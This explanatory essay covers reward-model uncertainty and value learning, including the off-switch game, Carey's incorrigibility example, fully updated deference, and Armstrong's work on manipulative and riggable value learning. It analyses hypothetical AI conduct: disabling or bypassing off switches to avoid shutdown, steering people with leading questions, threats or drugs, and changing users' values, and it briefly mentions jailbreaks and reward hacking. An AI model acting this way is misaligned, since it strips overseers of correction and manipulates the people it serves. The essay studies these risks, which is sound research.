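Statisticians call uncertainty *epistemic* if more answers could remove it, and *aleatoric* if it would remain after any number of answers. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for measuring epistemic uncertainty in reward models, gives each option a range of plausible rewards instead of one number. The lowest plausible chance that a person prefers A to B comes from the bottom of A's range and the top of B's, and the highest comes from the top of A's range and the bottom of B's. If both replies have ranges centered on 1, the best guess is a 50% chance that the user chooses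 the frank one. With ranges of 1 ± 0.2, that chance is between 40% and 60%, so the user is close to indifferent. With ranges of 1 ± 2, it is between 2% and 98%, so the user's preference is almost entirely unknown.

These bounds can overstate a system's uncertainty. Choices reveal only differences in reward, so a system may be unsure how good two replies are but still be sure which is better. *RewardUQ* limits this problem by adding a training penalty that pushes the two rewards in each pair to sum to zero.

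### From feature weights to networks

The simplest belief covers the weights of a few features chosen by the designer, such as frankness and reassurance. Markov chain Monte Carlo draws a sample of possible weightings, in which the more probable ones appear more often. The sample can have several separate peaks. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) describes the procedure as the gold standard for approximating a belief, but it is very hard to use on models with many parameters, so it suits a robot with a handful of features better than a neural network.

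A weighted sum also cannot represent some ordinary tastes. The mixed reply about the cake scores 1 for frankness and 1 for reassurance, so its reward is 1 whatever the user's weighting. The better of the other two replies always has a reward of at least 1, so no weighting makes the mixed reply the clear favourite, although plenty of people would like an answer that is both honest and kind. If such a user keeps choosing the mixed reply over each of the others, the weighting that best fits these choices is *w* = 0.5, which makes all three replies equally good. As the choices accumulate, the assistant's belief concentrates around that value, and the assistant becomes nearly certain that the user is indifferent.

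A *Gaussian process* estimates the reward of each option directly, without needing a weighted sum, and tracks how uncertain each estimate is. It assumes that similar options have similar rewards, so an answer about one reply changes the estimates for similar replies a lot and for very different ones hardly at all. The estimates therefore remain uncertain for the kinds of option the system has not asked about. Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues used this method to teach robots, and it could represent the user who likes the mixed reply best. The designer still has to define similarity, and in the standard method the computation grows with the cube of the amount of data. The method also works poorly when options have many features, because then few options are similar enough for an answer about one to improve the estimate for another by much.

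Neural networks can learn their own features, but they have thousands or billions of parameters. Researchers usually measure their uncertainty with an *ensemble*, a set of networks that learn from the same answers but start from different random values. The average of the networks' rewards is the estimate, and the standard deviation is the uncertainty. Christiano and colleagues used an ensemble to pick pairs of clips. Training five networks takes about five times as much computation as training one, so some researchers use one large pretrained model and train only several small final layers on top of it.

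A small ensemble gives a coarse measure of uncertainty. Zhou and Biyik use five networks, a common number. If the system counts only which option each network prefers, the only possible splits are five to none, four to one and three to two, so many of the 150,000 candidate queries in their experiments would tie. The networks may also agree where they lack evidence. If all five learn about the train driver only from common situations, they may all end up simply counting the people harmed, and their agreement would wrongly indicate low uncertainty.

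In *RewardUQ*, model size and the choice of starting model had the most effect on the results. Most earlier studies started from general-purpose language models, and the comparison suggests that many would have done better with models already tuned to predict rewards.

Other methods avoid training several networks. *Dropout* trains one network and switches off a random part of it for each prediction, so it can stand in for many. This takes little compute, but Zhou and Biyik cite earlier work that found it a poor approximation to the belief. The *Laplace approximation* puts a bell-shaped belief around the best guess, with a width that depends on how quickly the fit to the data worsens nearby. It misses more distant reward functions that fit equally well. A third method runs Markov chain Monte Carlo on only the network's final layer and treats the earlier layers as known.

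### PreferenceEKF

Zhou and Biyik propose a method called PreferenceEKF, which tracks uncertainty in a small part of a network's parameter space. Networks usually have many more parameters than a task requires, so good solutions often lie in a much smaller space. The method first trains a network on eight answered queries and saves 200 snapshots of its parameters along the way. A matrix technique called singular value decomposition then finds the main directions in which the parameters moved. From that point the system adjusts only 200 numbers, *z*, and converts them into a full network with

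$$\theta = Az + \theta_*$$

Here θ\* is the network at the end of the warm-up training and *A* contains the directions.

The belief is a bell-shaped distribution over *z*, with a mean and a table of covariances. The table records how uncertain each number in *z* is and how errors in different numbers are correlated. It has 40,000 entries. The networks in the main experiments have 4,096 connections between the two hidden layers alone, and a table for those would have almost 17 million entries.

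After each answer, the system updates this belief with an *extended Kalman filter*, a standard tool in robotics for tracking a quantity through noisy measurements. The filter calculates the answer's probability under the Bradley-Terry formula and shifts the mean further when the answer was less likely. The shift is also larger if the belief is uncertain, and smaller if the designer has set a higher noise level for the answers. Because the filter requires a linear function, it replaces the Bradley-Terry curve with its tangent at the current estimate. The system does not need to revisit earlier answers. To choose its next question, it draws 100 values of *z*, turns them into 100 networks, and calculates the information gain of each candidate from their predictions.

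Zhou and Biyik tested PreferenceEKF on 12 control tasks, which included simulated walking robots, a hand that twirls a pen, and mazes. Simulated users answered 60 questions per task and got roughly 5% to 15% of them wrong. PreferenceEKF predicted held-out answers better than the ensemble, dropout and the Laplace approximation, and about as well as sampling the final layer. A run with chosen questions took 12 minutes with PreferenceEKF, compared with 13 hours for sampling the final layer. PreferenceEKF was also about five times as fast as the ensemble. Zhou and Biyik acknowledge that the comparison favoured PreferenceEKF, because the other methods retrained on all earlier answers after each new one. But when they limited every method to the same amount of computation, PreferenceEKF was still the fastest, and the ensemble, dropout and the Laplace approximation failed to learn the preferences.

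However, choosing the questions barely helped PreferenceEKF. On a score for how quickly the predictions improved, information-gain questions beat random ones by 0.01, which was not statistically significant. The ensemble gained 0.12 from choosing its questions. PreferenceEKF may have had less to gain because it already predicted fairly well after the warm-up. The experiments are therefore good evidence that its belief is accurate and takes little compute, but weak evidence that a better belief leads to better questions. When Zhou and Biyik used the learned reward functions to train robots, the robots performed similarly under all the methods.

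They also tried answers from real people in a crowdsourced data set. None of the five methods predicted these answers well, and none did better with chosen questions than with random ones. Zhou and Biyik designed the method for one person's preferences. They suspect people in the crowd had different preferences, which a belief with a single peak can't represent. The small space adds another risk, since the belief can become narrow even if no value of *z* produces the user's actual reward function.

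### Disagreement between people

Suppose 100 people answer the question about the dry cake, and 50 of them choose each reply. If the assistant considers only *w* = 0.75 and *w* = 0.25, the answers cancel out and its belief in each ends at 50%, where it began. If the designer adds *w* = 0.5 as a third hypothesis, equally likely at the start, the same answers raise the probability of *w* = 0.5 above 99.99%. The assistant then appears to know that users are indifferent, even though all 100 people may have cared which reply they got.

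*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects people's answers but is not an input to the reward model. It may be who is answering, the day of the week, or the instructions the person received. In one example, a college admissions assistant asks users whether they want information about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students in the United States. Most users come from richer families and prefer other content, so the assistant learns to mention the grant less.

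For example, suppose 80% of users value essay tips 1 unit more than grant information, while the other 20% value grant information 10 units more. Grant information is then better by 1.2 units on average. But if everyone picks the option they prefer, 80% of the answers favour essay tips, and the reward model ranks those higher because the answers show which option each person prefers but not by how much.

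Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a reward model trained on such data ranks options by *Borda count*, a voting rule that scores each option by the average share of people who prefer it to each alternative. A system that invents options can therefore change how existing options rank by adding a new one. Suppose 60% of people rank three replies A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. If the system asks only about A and B, A comes first with 60%. If it also asks about C, A's average is still 60%, but B's is now 70%, because 40% prefer B to A and everybody prefers B to C. B now comes first, although most people prefer A to B and nobody prefers C to B. The people who want A could return it to first place by pretending to prefer C to B, and the paper warns that annotators can have an incentive to misreport in this way.

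The proof assumes that the system compares every pair of options equally often. An active learner compares some pairs more often than others, so its ranking can also depend on which pairs it selected.

The paper's remedy is to learn a distribution of scores for each option. A reply that everybody finds mediocre gets a narrow distribution, while one that half the people love and half hate gets a wide one. On chatbot data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, the method detected the conflict between the two aims without access to the raters' instructions. It also helped against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a chatbot's safety training. When the researchers made the reward model cautious about options with widely spread scores, it favoured jailbroken responses much less often.

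An average and a spread can still miss how ratings are grouped. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) found that human ratings often form clusters or opposing camps instead of scattering around an average. Its reward model can give an option a distribution with several peaks, and does so more often where people disagree more.

Collecting more answers measures a disagreement more precisely but does not remove it, so a system needs to measure disagreement and ignorance separately. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) measures ignorance by the spread across an ensemble and disagreement by the spread across several people's ratings of the same action. The repeated ratings use up answers that could have gone to new questions. A model's own confidence is not an adequate substitute for these ratings. In a study of content moderation, *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*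 (2026) found that confidence in a single answer missed disagreement between people, though some of it appeared in the spread of the model's answers to several narrower questions.

The two measures overlap in practice. *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift* (2026) tested them on photographs of faces for which people had labelled the emotion. The aleatoric measure correlated with disagreement between the labellers at 0.66, but the epistemic measure also did at 0.59, so a high epistemic score did not reflect only a lack of evidence. Using both measures still helped, because no single score can separate ambiguous faces, which mostly had high aleatoric scores, from unfamiliar images, which mostly had high epistemic ones.

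### Options that people cannot compare

A person may also prefer neither option without being indifferent between them. *AI-assisted rational decision-making* (Villiger, 2026) gives the example of choosing between becoming a physician, which is about helping others, and becoming a philosopher, which is about pursuing truth. Neither career seems better, but few people would be content to choose by tossing a coin.

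Philosophers have offered several explanations for such cases. The person may lack relevant knowledge, "better" may be too vague to settle the matter, or the values may have no common measure. Ruth Chang has developed another view, that the options are *on a par*. This means they are comparable and in the same region of value, but neither is better and they are not exactly equal.

One way to test whether two options are equal is to improve one slightly. Someone indifferent between careers in medicine and philosophy should choose medicine if it comes with an extra £500 a year. Most people who are torn between them would remain torn, although they would certainly prefer the medical job with the extra £500 to the same job without it. No reward function can reproduce these preferences. If medicine and philosophy have the same reward, the Bradley-Terry formula gives the improved medical job the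 same chance of beating the original medical job as of beating the philosophy job.

The test can rule out indifference, but it can't distinguish parity from a person's ignorance of what the careers would be like. Villiger argues that it is almost impossible to infer parity from behaviour. Suppose tennis and football are on a par for someone. If they commit to tennis, they will choose it again next time, as if they had always preferred it, but if they pick it without committing, they may switch to football, as if they were indifferent. Villiger suggests programming systems to look for signs of parity, such as a conflict between different kinds of value in which neither dominates, but only sketches how this might work.

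A simpler precaution is to let people answer "I can't compare these" and to record those answers separately, instead of discarding them as Christiano and colleagues did.

### The off-switch game

Some researchers want machines to be uncertain about values because they hope an uncertain machine will let people correct it, a reason that has little to do with asking good questions. Much of this work uses *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning* (CIRL), a type of game between a human and a robot. Both players try to maximise the human's reward, but only the human knows the reward function, so the robot has to learn about it from what the human does.

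*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applies this idea to switching off a robot. The robot is considering an action and has three options. It can take the action at once, which includes disabling the off switch. It can switch itself off, for a reward of 0. Or it can defer by proposing the action and waiting for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

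Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that the action is worth +1 to the human and a 40% chance that it is worth −1. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 − 0.4, or 0.2. If the human never errs, deferring has an expected value of 0.6, because the human allows the good action and stops the bad one. The difference of 0.4 is the value of the information in the human's decision.

If the human makes the wrong decision 20% of the time, the robot takes a good action with probability 0.6 × 0.8 and a bad one with probability 0.4 × 0.2, so the expected value of deferring is 0.48 − 0.08 = 0.4. The table compares this with the value for a robot that is 90% sure.

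| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Act at once | Defer to a human who never errs | Defer to a human who errs 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 90% | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.7 |

The robot that is 90% sure does better by acting at once than by deferring to the fallible human. With these payoffs, acting is worth 2*p* − 1 for a robot with confidence *p*, and deferring to a human with error rate *e* is worth *p* − *e*. The robot therefore stops deferring once *p* exceeds 1 − *e* (80% here), when it is more confident in its action than in the human's judgement.

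Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring is never worse than the alternatives if the human is perfectly rational, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could turn out either way. They also consider a human who makes more mistakes when less is at stake. If the robot's belief about the action's value is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², its incentive to defer is

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\dot{\pi}] - |\mu|\,P(C)$$

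Here $\dot{\pi}$ measures how quickly the human's chance of allowing the action rises with its value, and *P*(*C*) is the chance that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with the human's sensitivity to the action's value. The second is what the robot would expect to lose if the human's decisions were random. If the human's decision does not depend on the action's value, the first term is zero and the robot has no reason to defer.

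They don't think a robot should always defer to people. For example, it would be irresponsible to put a big red off switch within reach of an unaccompanied toddler riding to preschool in a self-driving car. In their calculations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to defer but less useful, and the loss was larger when it had more actions to choose from.

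### Carey's objection

The argument for deference assumes that the robot's uncertainty covers the mistakes people would want to correct. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example where it does not. A robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky action worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. The human knows the risky action's value and gives the robot an order. There is a 10% chance that a programmer has typed a plus sign in place of a minus, which makes the robot calculate the bad outcome as +54 instead of −50.

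The faulty robot is still uncertain whether the risky action is worth 2 or 54, but both numbers are larger than 1, so nothing the human says can affect its choice. Adding an off switch doesn't help, since the robot values being switched off at 0. There is a 5% chance that the robot is faulty and the risky action is bad, which is enough to bring the human's average result down to about −1, even if the human gives the best possible orders.

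Hard-wiring the robot to obey the off switch solves this version of the problem. The human can always order the safe action and switch the robot off if it tries the risky one, which is worth 0.9 on average. But the faulty robot has a reason to bypass the switch if it can. Carey therefore argues for a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately and that works even if the rest of the system is wrong. The robot would also need to have no incentive to remove the module. Carey thinks such systems can feasibly be described within the CIRL framework.

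Carey points out that the trouble caused by a sign error, which may sound contrived, can also come from a wrong starting belief. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) analysed systems that infer a reward function from behaviour and found that even very mild errors in the assumed link between values and behaviour can lead to very large errors in the inferred rewards.

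### Fully updated deference

Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, raised an objection that applies even if nobody has made a programming error, which it calls the problem of *fully updated deference*. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes it as a reply to the Berkeley group led by Stuart Russell, one of the four researchers behind the off-switch game. The robot defers because the human knows something it does not. But if the robot learned that information by watching or questioning people, it would have no further reason to defer.

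In the game, for example, suppose the robot is 60% confident that the action is good and can ask the fallible human about it three times, with each answer independently right 80% of the time. If two of the three answers are "yes", its confidence rises to 86%, above the 80% at which it stops deferring, so it prefers to act even if the human then reaches for the switch. Disabling the switch, asking three times and then deciding for itself is worth about 0.5 to the robot, compared with 0.4 for deferring straight away. A robot that foresees this has a reason to avoid being switched off before it has finished learning. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention the same limitation of their game, in which the human's decision about the switch is the robot's only source of information.

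This would do no harm if the robot were sure to learn the right values. Yudkowsky worries that it would not, because nobody knows how to specify a starting belief that leads to the right values after the robot has learned from the evidence. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour and is unsure only about the colour. It has reason to ask people about colours, but no answer would make it doubt that it should make paperclips.

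Defenders of explicit uncertainty accept much of this argument but disagree about what it shows. If a machine has learned what people want, they argue, it should sometimes overrule them, as the car should overrule the toddler. They add that an attempt to switch a machine off is strong evidence that it is doing something wrong, so a machine with a sound model of people would stop. It would also have good reason to keep learning for a long time before doing anything drastic. A machine with a billion years ahead of it should spend a thousand of them learning a single bit of information if that had more than a one-in-a-million chance of doubling the value of the outcome.

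These replies depend on the machine having a good model of people and a starting belief that gives the truth a reasonable probability. The defenders concede this, and many of them regard CIRL as a definition of cooperation between a person and a machine, not as a design for a machine. *Future directions for ambitious value learning*, an essay sympathetic to this research, accepts that uncertainty does not solve the problem of finding a reward function that is safe to maximise. Once the machine has learned all it can, it maximises the average of the remaining reward functions, which is itself a single reward function.

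Critics and defenders still disagree about how accurate the model has to be. Critics fear that a small error about how people choose could lead to a slightly wrong reward function, and that a powerful machine maximising it could still cause a catastrophe. Defenders answer that so much evidence shows people do not want to be killed that a modest error would be unlikely to hide that fact. Carey's example suggests that this is true only if the machine can still learn from the evidence despite the error, because his faulty robot would ignore any amount of it.

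Some defenders also see a practical obstacle. Training shapes how a neural network behaves in the situations it encounters, but many internal processes could produce the same behaviour, and only some would involve uncertainty about what people want. PreferenceEKF keeps an explicit belief, but it covers 200 numbers and one person's preferences, and Zhou and Biyik do not know whether the approach would work for reward models the size of large language models.

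## Theory: when asking changes the answer

The scores used to rank questions treat each answer as a measurement of values the person already has. But the wording and timing of a question can affect the answer, and a capable system may predict how. If designers also reward the system for satisfying whatever values it learns, it has a reason to ask questions that lead to values it can easily satisfy.

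Stuart Armstrong called this behaviour motivated value selection in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (2015), and listed some ways a machine could do it. It could direct certain questions to certain people, or wait until they were tired. It could use ambiguous words or leading questions. It could also pick whichever version of a dilemma suited it, since people react differently to diverting a train with a lever and to pushing somebody in front of it, although the two cases are formally similar. In extreme cases, it could threaten people, or take over the communication channel and send itself the answers.

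### Cake or death

Armstrong's main example comes from an Eddie Izzard sketch. A machine gives equal probability to two theories, one that baking people cakes is valuable and one that killing them is. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and each cake or death counts as 1 if the matching theory is right. Before acting, it can ask a person which theory is right.

If the machine can't predict the answer, it should ask. Half the time it will bake one cake, worth 1, and half the time it will cause three deaths, worth 3, so asking is worth 2 on average. Without asking it would cause three deaths and have a 50% chance of being right, which is worth 1.5. (A badly designed machine might judge its later actions by its present, undecided values. It would count only half of each result, value asking at 1, and stay silent.)

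Now suppose the machine has worked out that the person will say "cake". Asking is then worth only 1, while not asking is still worth 1.5, because the machine's values change only when it receives the answer. It therefore avoids the question and causes three deaths. If cakes had been easier to produce than deaths, it would have given up some reward to ask.

Ordinary beliefs should follow a rule called *conservation of expected evidence*. The average of the beliefs that someone might hold after an observation, weighted by how likely they are to end up with each one, must equal their current belief. For example, a forecaster who is certain that tomorrow's data will raise their estimate of the chance of rain to 80% should say 80% today. Armstrong proposed a version for values, under which no action can change the expected probability that a given value is right.

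That rule is still too weak. Suppose the machine can produce three of one thing and one of the other, but won't find out which is the easy one until just before it acts. A reliable person offers to tell it that the right option is the hard one. Hearing this leaves cake and death at 50% each, so the rule holds. But the machine now expects to earn 1 instead of 1.5, so it has a reason not to listen. Armstrong therefore required the rule to hold given any fact *h*, for every value *u* and action *a*:

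$$\mathbb{E}\big[P(u \text{ is right} \mid h, a)\big] = P(u \text{ is right} \mid h)$$

He did not know how to build such a machine, and suspected that the condition might be too strong to be useful. His alternative was to compensate the machine whenever its values change, by exactly the amount it expects to lose or gain from the change, so that it has no reason to resist or seek new values. However, the machine would sacrifice anything it might value later for a tiny gain now, and might not maintain the mechanism that updates its values.

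### Are the most valuable questions manipulative?

Armstrong returned to the subject in a 2018 forum post, *Reward function learning*. A commenter there proposed active learning, in which the system would ask people about the cases with the highest value of information. Armstrong objected that this could be extremely manipulative. Some series of questions might lead people to conclude that they want the machine to lobotomise them and keep them in drugged bliss. Those answers would greatly change what the machine should do, so it would have a reason to look for the questions that produce them.

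The commenter replied that the machine gains no information from an answer it can already predict, and that a learner that obeys conservation of expected evidence cannot expect a series of questions to shift its conclusion in a chosen direction. The commenter added that if the machine is truly unsure whether people want lobotomies, they should be glad that it asks. The commenter conceded that the scheme fails if the machine is almost certain of something false, because it then has little reason to ask.

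Armstrong answered that this assumes the machine asks because it needs information. If its programmers have made a human "yes" count as permission, the machine may need the "yes" even when it knows what the person will say.

The dry cake example shows how much this matters. The assistant starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the user wants reassurance, and it can choose between three wordings. It expects 80% of users to say yes to wording A, "Would you like some encouragement?", and 20% to say yes to wording B, "Should I keep quiet about what went wrong?" The third wording is neutral. The table gives one set of response rates that would produce these figures.

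| Wording | "Yes" if the user wants reassurance | "Yes" if the user wants frankness | Belief in reassurance after "yes" | Belief after "no" | Average belief afterwards | Average if answers count at face value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 65% | 59% | 13% | 50% | 80% |
| B | 35% | 5% | 88% | 41% | 50% | 20% |
| Neutral | 80% | 20% | 80% | 20% | 50% | 50% |

An assistant that uses Bayes' rule gives little weight to a "yes" to wording A, because most users would say it anyway, and a lot of weight to a "no". Its belief after the answer averages 50% whichever wording it picks. An assistant that takes answers at face value moves to 100% after any "yes" and to 0% after any "no". It will conclude that the user wants reassurance 80% or 20% of the time, depending on the wording, so it can largely choose its conclusion by choosing how to ask.

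Suppose reassurance scores 2 with a user who wants it, because it is easy to do well, while frank advice scores 1 with a user who wants that, and the wrong kind of reply scores 0. The face-value assistant expects an average of 1.8 from wording A, the leading question, and 1.5 from the neutral wording, so it chooses wording A. But it mistakenly counts users who said "yes" but wanted frank advice as satisfied. The true averages are about 1.13 for wording A and 1.2 for the neutral wording. The Bayesian assistant calculates these correctly and asks the neutral question.

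So the commenter is right about a Bayesian learner with an accurate model of how wording affects people, and Armstrong is right about one that takes people at their word. Armstrong also objected that when a machine asks about someone's preferences, the machine learns something, the person learns something about themselves, and the person forms new preferences. He thought that these effects could not be cleanly separated, and that people need to form new preferences because their existing ones are so messy and incomplete. The commenter agreed about this need, but thought the machine could act on its best guess and accept whatever changes people made, without forecasting them. Such a machine could not plan to change anyone, but it might still do so by accident.

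### Riggable and uninfluenceable learning

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gave precise definitions for systems that act while still learning what to value. In its example, a child choosing between banking and medicine will accept the answer of whichever parent they ask. Choosing banking earns a reward of 10 if banking is the right career, and choosing medicine earns 1 if medicine is.

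A *learning process* is any rule that assigns probabilities to reward functions, given the complete history *h* of what the system did and observed. It is *unriggable* if the expected reward function is the same whatever policy π the system follows from any point onwards. At the start, this means that

$$\sum_h P(h \mid \pi)\,\mathbb{E}[R \mid h] \;\text{ is the same for every } \pi$$

Otherwise the process is *riggable*. A process is *uninfluenceable* if the right reward function depends only on facts about the environment, μ, which the system can discover but not change:

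$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_\mu P(R \mid \mu)\,P(\mu \mid h)$$

If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable, because choosing a parent amounts to choosing a career. If the parents always agree but the child doesn't know on what, the process is uninfluenceable, because asking either one reveals the same fact. If each parent is independently equally likely to say either career, the process is unriggable, because the odds are the same whichever parent the child asks. But it is still influenceable, because when the parents disagree, the "right" career depends on whom the child asks.

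An unriggable learning process can still cause serious trouble. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a machine plays White or Black at chess, and the machine is meant to win for its side. Before the toss, it can reverse the rule so that it earns reward when its opponent wins. The chance that it will be rewarded for a White victory is 50% either way, so the process is unriggable. The machine still reverses the rule, because losing at chess is much easier than winning.

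The paper proves that every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. A weaker converse also holds. If the set of possible environments is large enough, every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same expected reward functions, and therefore the same best behaviour.

Riggable processes can lead to wasteful behaviour. If asking the mother reduces the reward by 1, a child who knows how both parents would answer still asks her, and gets 9 from banking instead of 1 from medicine. Yet asking the father would have been better for a future banker and for a future doctor, since both would have avoided the penalty. Under an unriggable process, the best policy never makes a choice that is certain to be worse by every candidate reward function. For any riggable process, the reward functions can be relabelled so that the best policy does make such a choice.

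The proposed fix is to ask what the system would have learned under a fixed policy. A machine told to maximise the reward function that someone will put in an envelope an hour from now can write that function itself. It would gain nothing by doing so if it instead had to maximise the function the person would have written had nobody switched the machine on.

The researchers tested this with a simulated robot on a small grid. Money lay to the north and a stethoscope to the south, and the father was one step away and the mother two. Each step carried a penalty of 0.1. The repaired robot's goal was whatever the mother would say if the robot went straight to her, and the researchers scored both robots by that standard.

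| What the robot knows about the parents | What the standard robot does | Reward it expects | Reward by the mother's answer | Repaired robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother will say banker, father doctor | Walks to the mother for an answer it already knows | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both will say doctor | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations are equally likely | Asks the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
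| They agree, with either answer equally likely | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

Uninfluenceable learning can still be learning about the wrong thing. *Reward function learning* gives the example of a household robot that asks an infant what to do and obeys the random answer. The learning would also be uninfluenceable if the robot found out what an adult wants and did the opposite. The property doesn't protect the person teaching the machine either. In a comment on *Learning and manipulating learning*, Armstrong's summary of the 2020 paper, a reader described a machine whose fixed goal is to make its teacher smile. The process is unriggable because nothing the machine does can alter that goal, but the machine has a strong incentive to inject the teacher with a drug that causes smiling.

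Preventing rigging also conflicts with human oversight. Armstrong and colleagues write that a process people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable. Designers would have to specify an unriggable one rigorously in advance, but a major reason for learning from people is that designers don't know what to specify. *Reward function learning* suggests that a little rigging may be acceptable if it brings other benefits.

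### Values as hidden causes

*(C)IRL is not solely a learning process* (Armstrong, 2016) argues that cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the framework behind the off-switch game, does not avoid rigging, even though the human's reward function is fixed before the robot acts. The framework specifies little about the human except that they know the reward function. A robot that assumed people were perfectly rational, and was able to manipulate them, could make them confirm whichever reward function was easiest to maximise.

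Paul Christiano, who led the work on learning from video clips, replied that he could not construct a Bayesian agent that behaved this way. The usual approach treats a person's values as hidden causes of what they say, and the robot infers the values from the words. If the robot predicts that it can make people say "yes" whatever they value, it will not treat that "yes" as evidence. If it doesn't predict this, it has no reason to try. In his view, the problem arises only if designers dictate how the robot must update on each answer, or treat the values as effects of its actions.

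A commenter called jessicata worked through an example with heroin. The robot thinks there is a 40% chance that a person likes heroin, which would make a dose worth 5, and a 60% chance that they don't, which would make it worth −5. A dose therefore has an expected value of −1. The robot also assumes that people report their tastes correctly 80% of the time, whether or not they have taken the drug. It predicts a 44% chance that the person will say they like heroin, with or without a dose, so it would learn nothing extra by giving one.

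In reality, a person might well ask for more after a forced dose. The robot can't exploit this effect because it doesn't foresee it. But if it gave the drug for some other reason and the person then said they liked it, its belief would rise from 40% to 73%, and it would have reason to give more. Treating values as hidden causes removes the motive to manipulate people, but the robot can still be misled by an answer its own actions distorted.

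Armstrong answered that a capable robot would learn to predict the request for more heroin, and would then need to explain it. If the robot assumes that people are rational, it may conclude that they like heroin when someone has forced it on them, so forcing heroin on them would satisfy a preference. The same reasoning implies that a person who reports perfect happiness at gunpoint enjoys being threatened.

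Christiano and jessicata thought that this required one model to predict what people do and another to interpret it, a design nobody had proposed. Armstrong disagreed, and he seems to be right, because a single model can include the strange preference and still predict the behaviour correctly. But the robot then already believes people have that preference before it acts, so it is not steering its own learning. Its model of people is misspecified, which could be just as harmful.

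Christiano conceded that building a model that separates people's values from their errors looks very hard, and he doubted it was possible. More data may not help because, as jessicata pointed out, someone who likes apples and someone who irrationally acts as if they do may behave identically.

A system has no incentive to steer its own learning if it treats values as facts that its actions can't change and uses the same model to predict answers and to interpret them. Designers can build such a system, but they don't yet know how to give it a model that reliably distinguishes a preference from the effect of a threat or a leading question. And people's values do change, sometimes because of what a machine has done.

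### Values that really change

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, model a person whose reward function can change, partly in response to a system's actions. In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob would rate the first exposure at −100, but it would turn him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each further one at +100. If the system adds up Bob's rating at each moment, the total is positive by the third exposure. The researchers argue that recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time have this kind of objective.

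If the person's values are fixed at the start, as in the hidden-cause model, the system gains nothing by making Bob easier to please. But if Bob was already a conspiracy theorist when the system learned his values, it would keep him one, and would pull him back if he changed his mind. Fixed values can even give a system a reason to change someone. Derek most wants to be a poet, but he would dislike the life once he had it. A system that serves his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, however unhappy he became.

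The paper compares eight possible objectives and finds a problem with each.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Locks in early values |
| Natural shifts | The person as they would have developed without the system | Gives up on improving that development, and can still cause unwanted influence |
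| Constrained real-time | The person at each moment, if the system leaves their development unchanged | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person now, looking one step ahead | Limits what the system can do, and still allows clickbait |
| Privileged reward | One version of the person, chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become | Often permits only inaction |

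Carroll and colleagues say that the usual training of language models on human comparisons is closest to final reward, because people judge a response after reading it. Training can therefore favour responses that win approval by flattering the reader, sounding authoritative or hiding information.

Limiting how far ahead a system plans doesn't reliably solve the problem either. A system that planned only one step ahead would have no reason to convert Bob, because the benefit comes later. But it would still show people clickbait, because it wouldn't account for the trust it loses afterwards.

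ParetoUD, the researchers' own proposal, allows a policy only if every version of the person would consider it at least as good as the system doing nothing. Among those policies, it selects one that can't be improved for one version without making it worse for another. This permits influence that every version would welcome, such as good teaching. But Bob's two selves disagree so completely that it permits only inaction.

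These toy examples prove that each objective can fail, but they don't show how often it would. They also assume that the system knows every reward function and how its actions change them. This makes the result more worrying, because the difficulty remains even when the system has nothing left to learn about the person. Improper influence can't be identified from the mathematics alone, because Bob's example can be retold with the same numbers so that the change seems good for him.

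The comparison with doing nothing is also hard to apply to questions. An assistant can compare asking about the cake with staying silent, but that comparison doesn't show which wording would reveal the user's existing preference and which would create a new one.

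## Simulated users: options made from scratch

A simulated user answers from a reward function that the researchers wrote beforehand, so questions never change its mind, and it never gets tired. The researchers can also measure exactly how close a system gets to that function. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) say in *B-Pref*, a set of standard tests for learning from preferences, that relying on real people makes quick evaluation impractical, but that simulating people as having perfect preferences is unrealistic. The tests of ReQueST and Info-Synth, two systems that invent their own options, still rely mostly on simulated users.

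### ReQueST

A machine that learns by trial and error usually has to do something harmful before anyone can tell it not to. *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* (Leike and Reddy, 2019) gives the examples of a robot that drives into a ditch and a system that writes an embarrassing email to somebody's boss. ReQueST, which Reddy and colleagues introduced in 2019, simulates such behaviour instead of carrying it out, and the user labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral rather than comparing behaviours.

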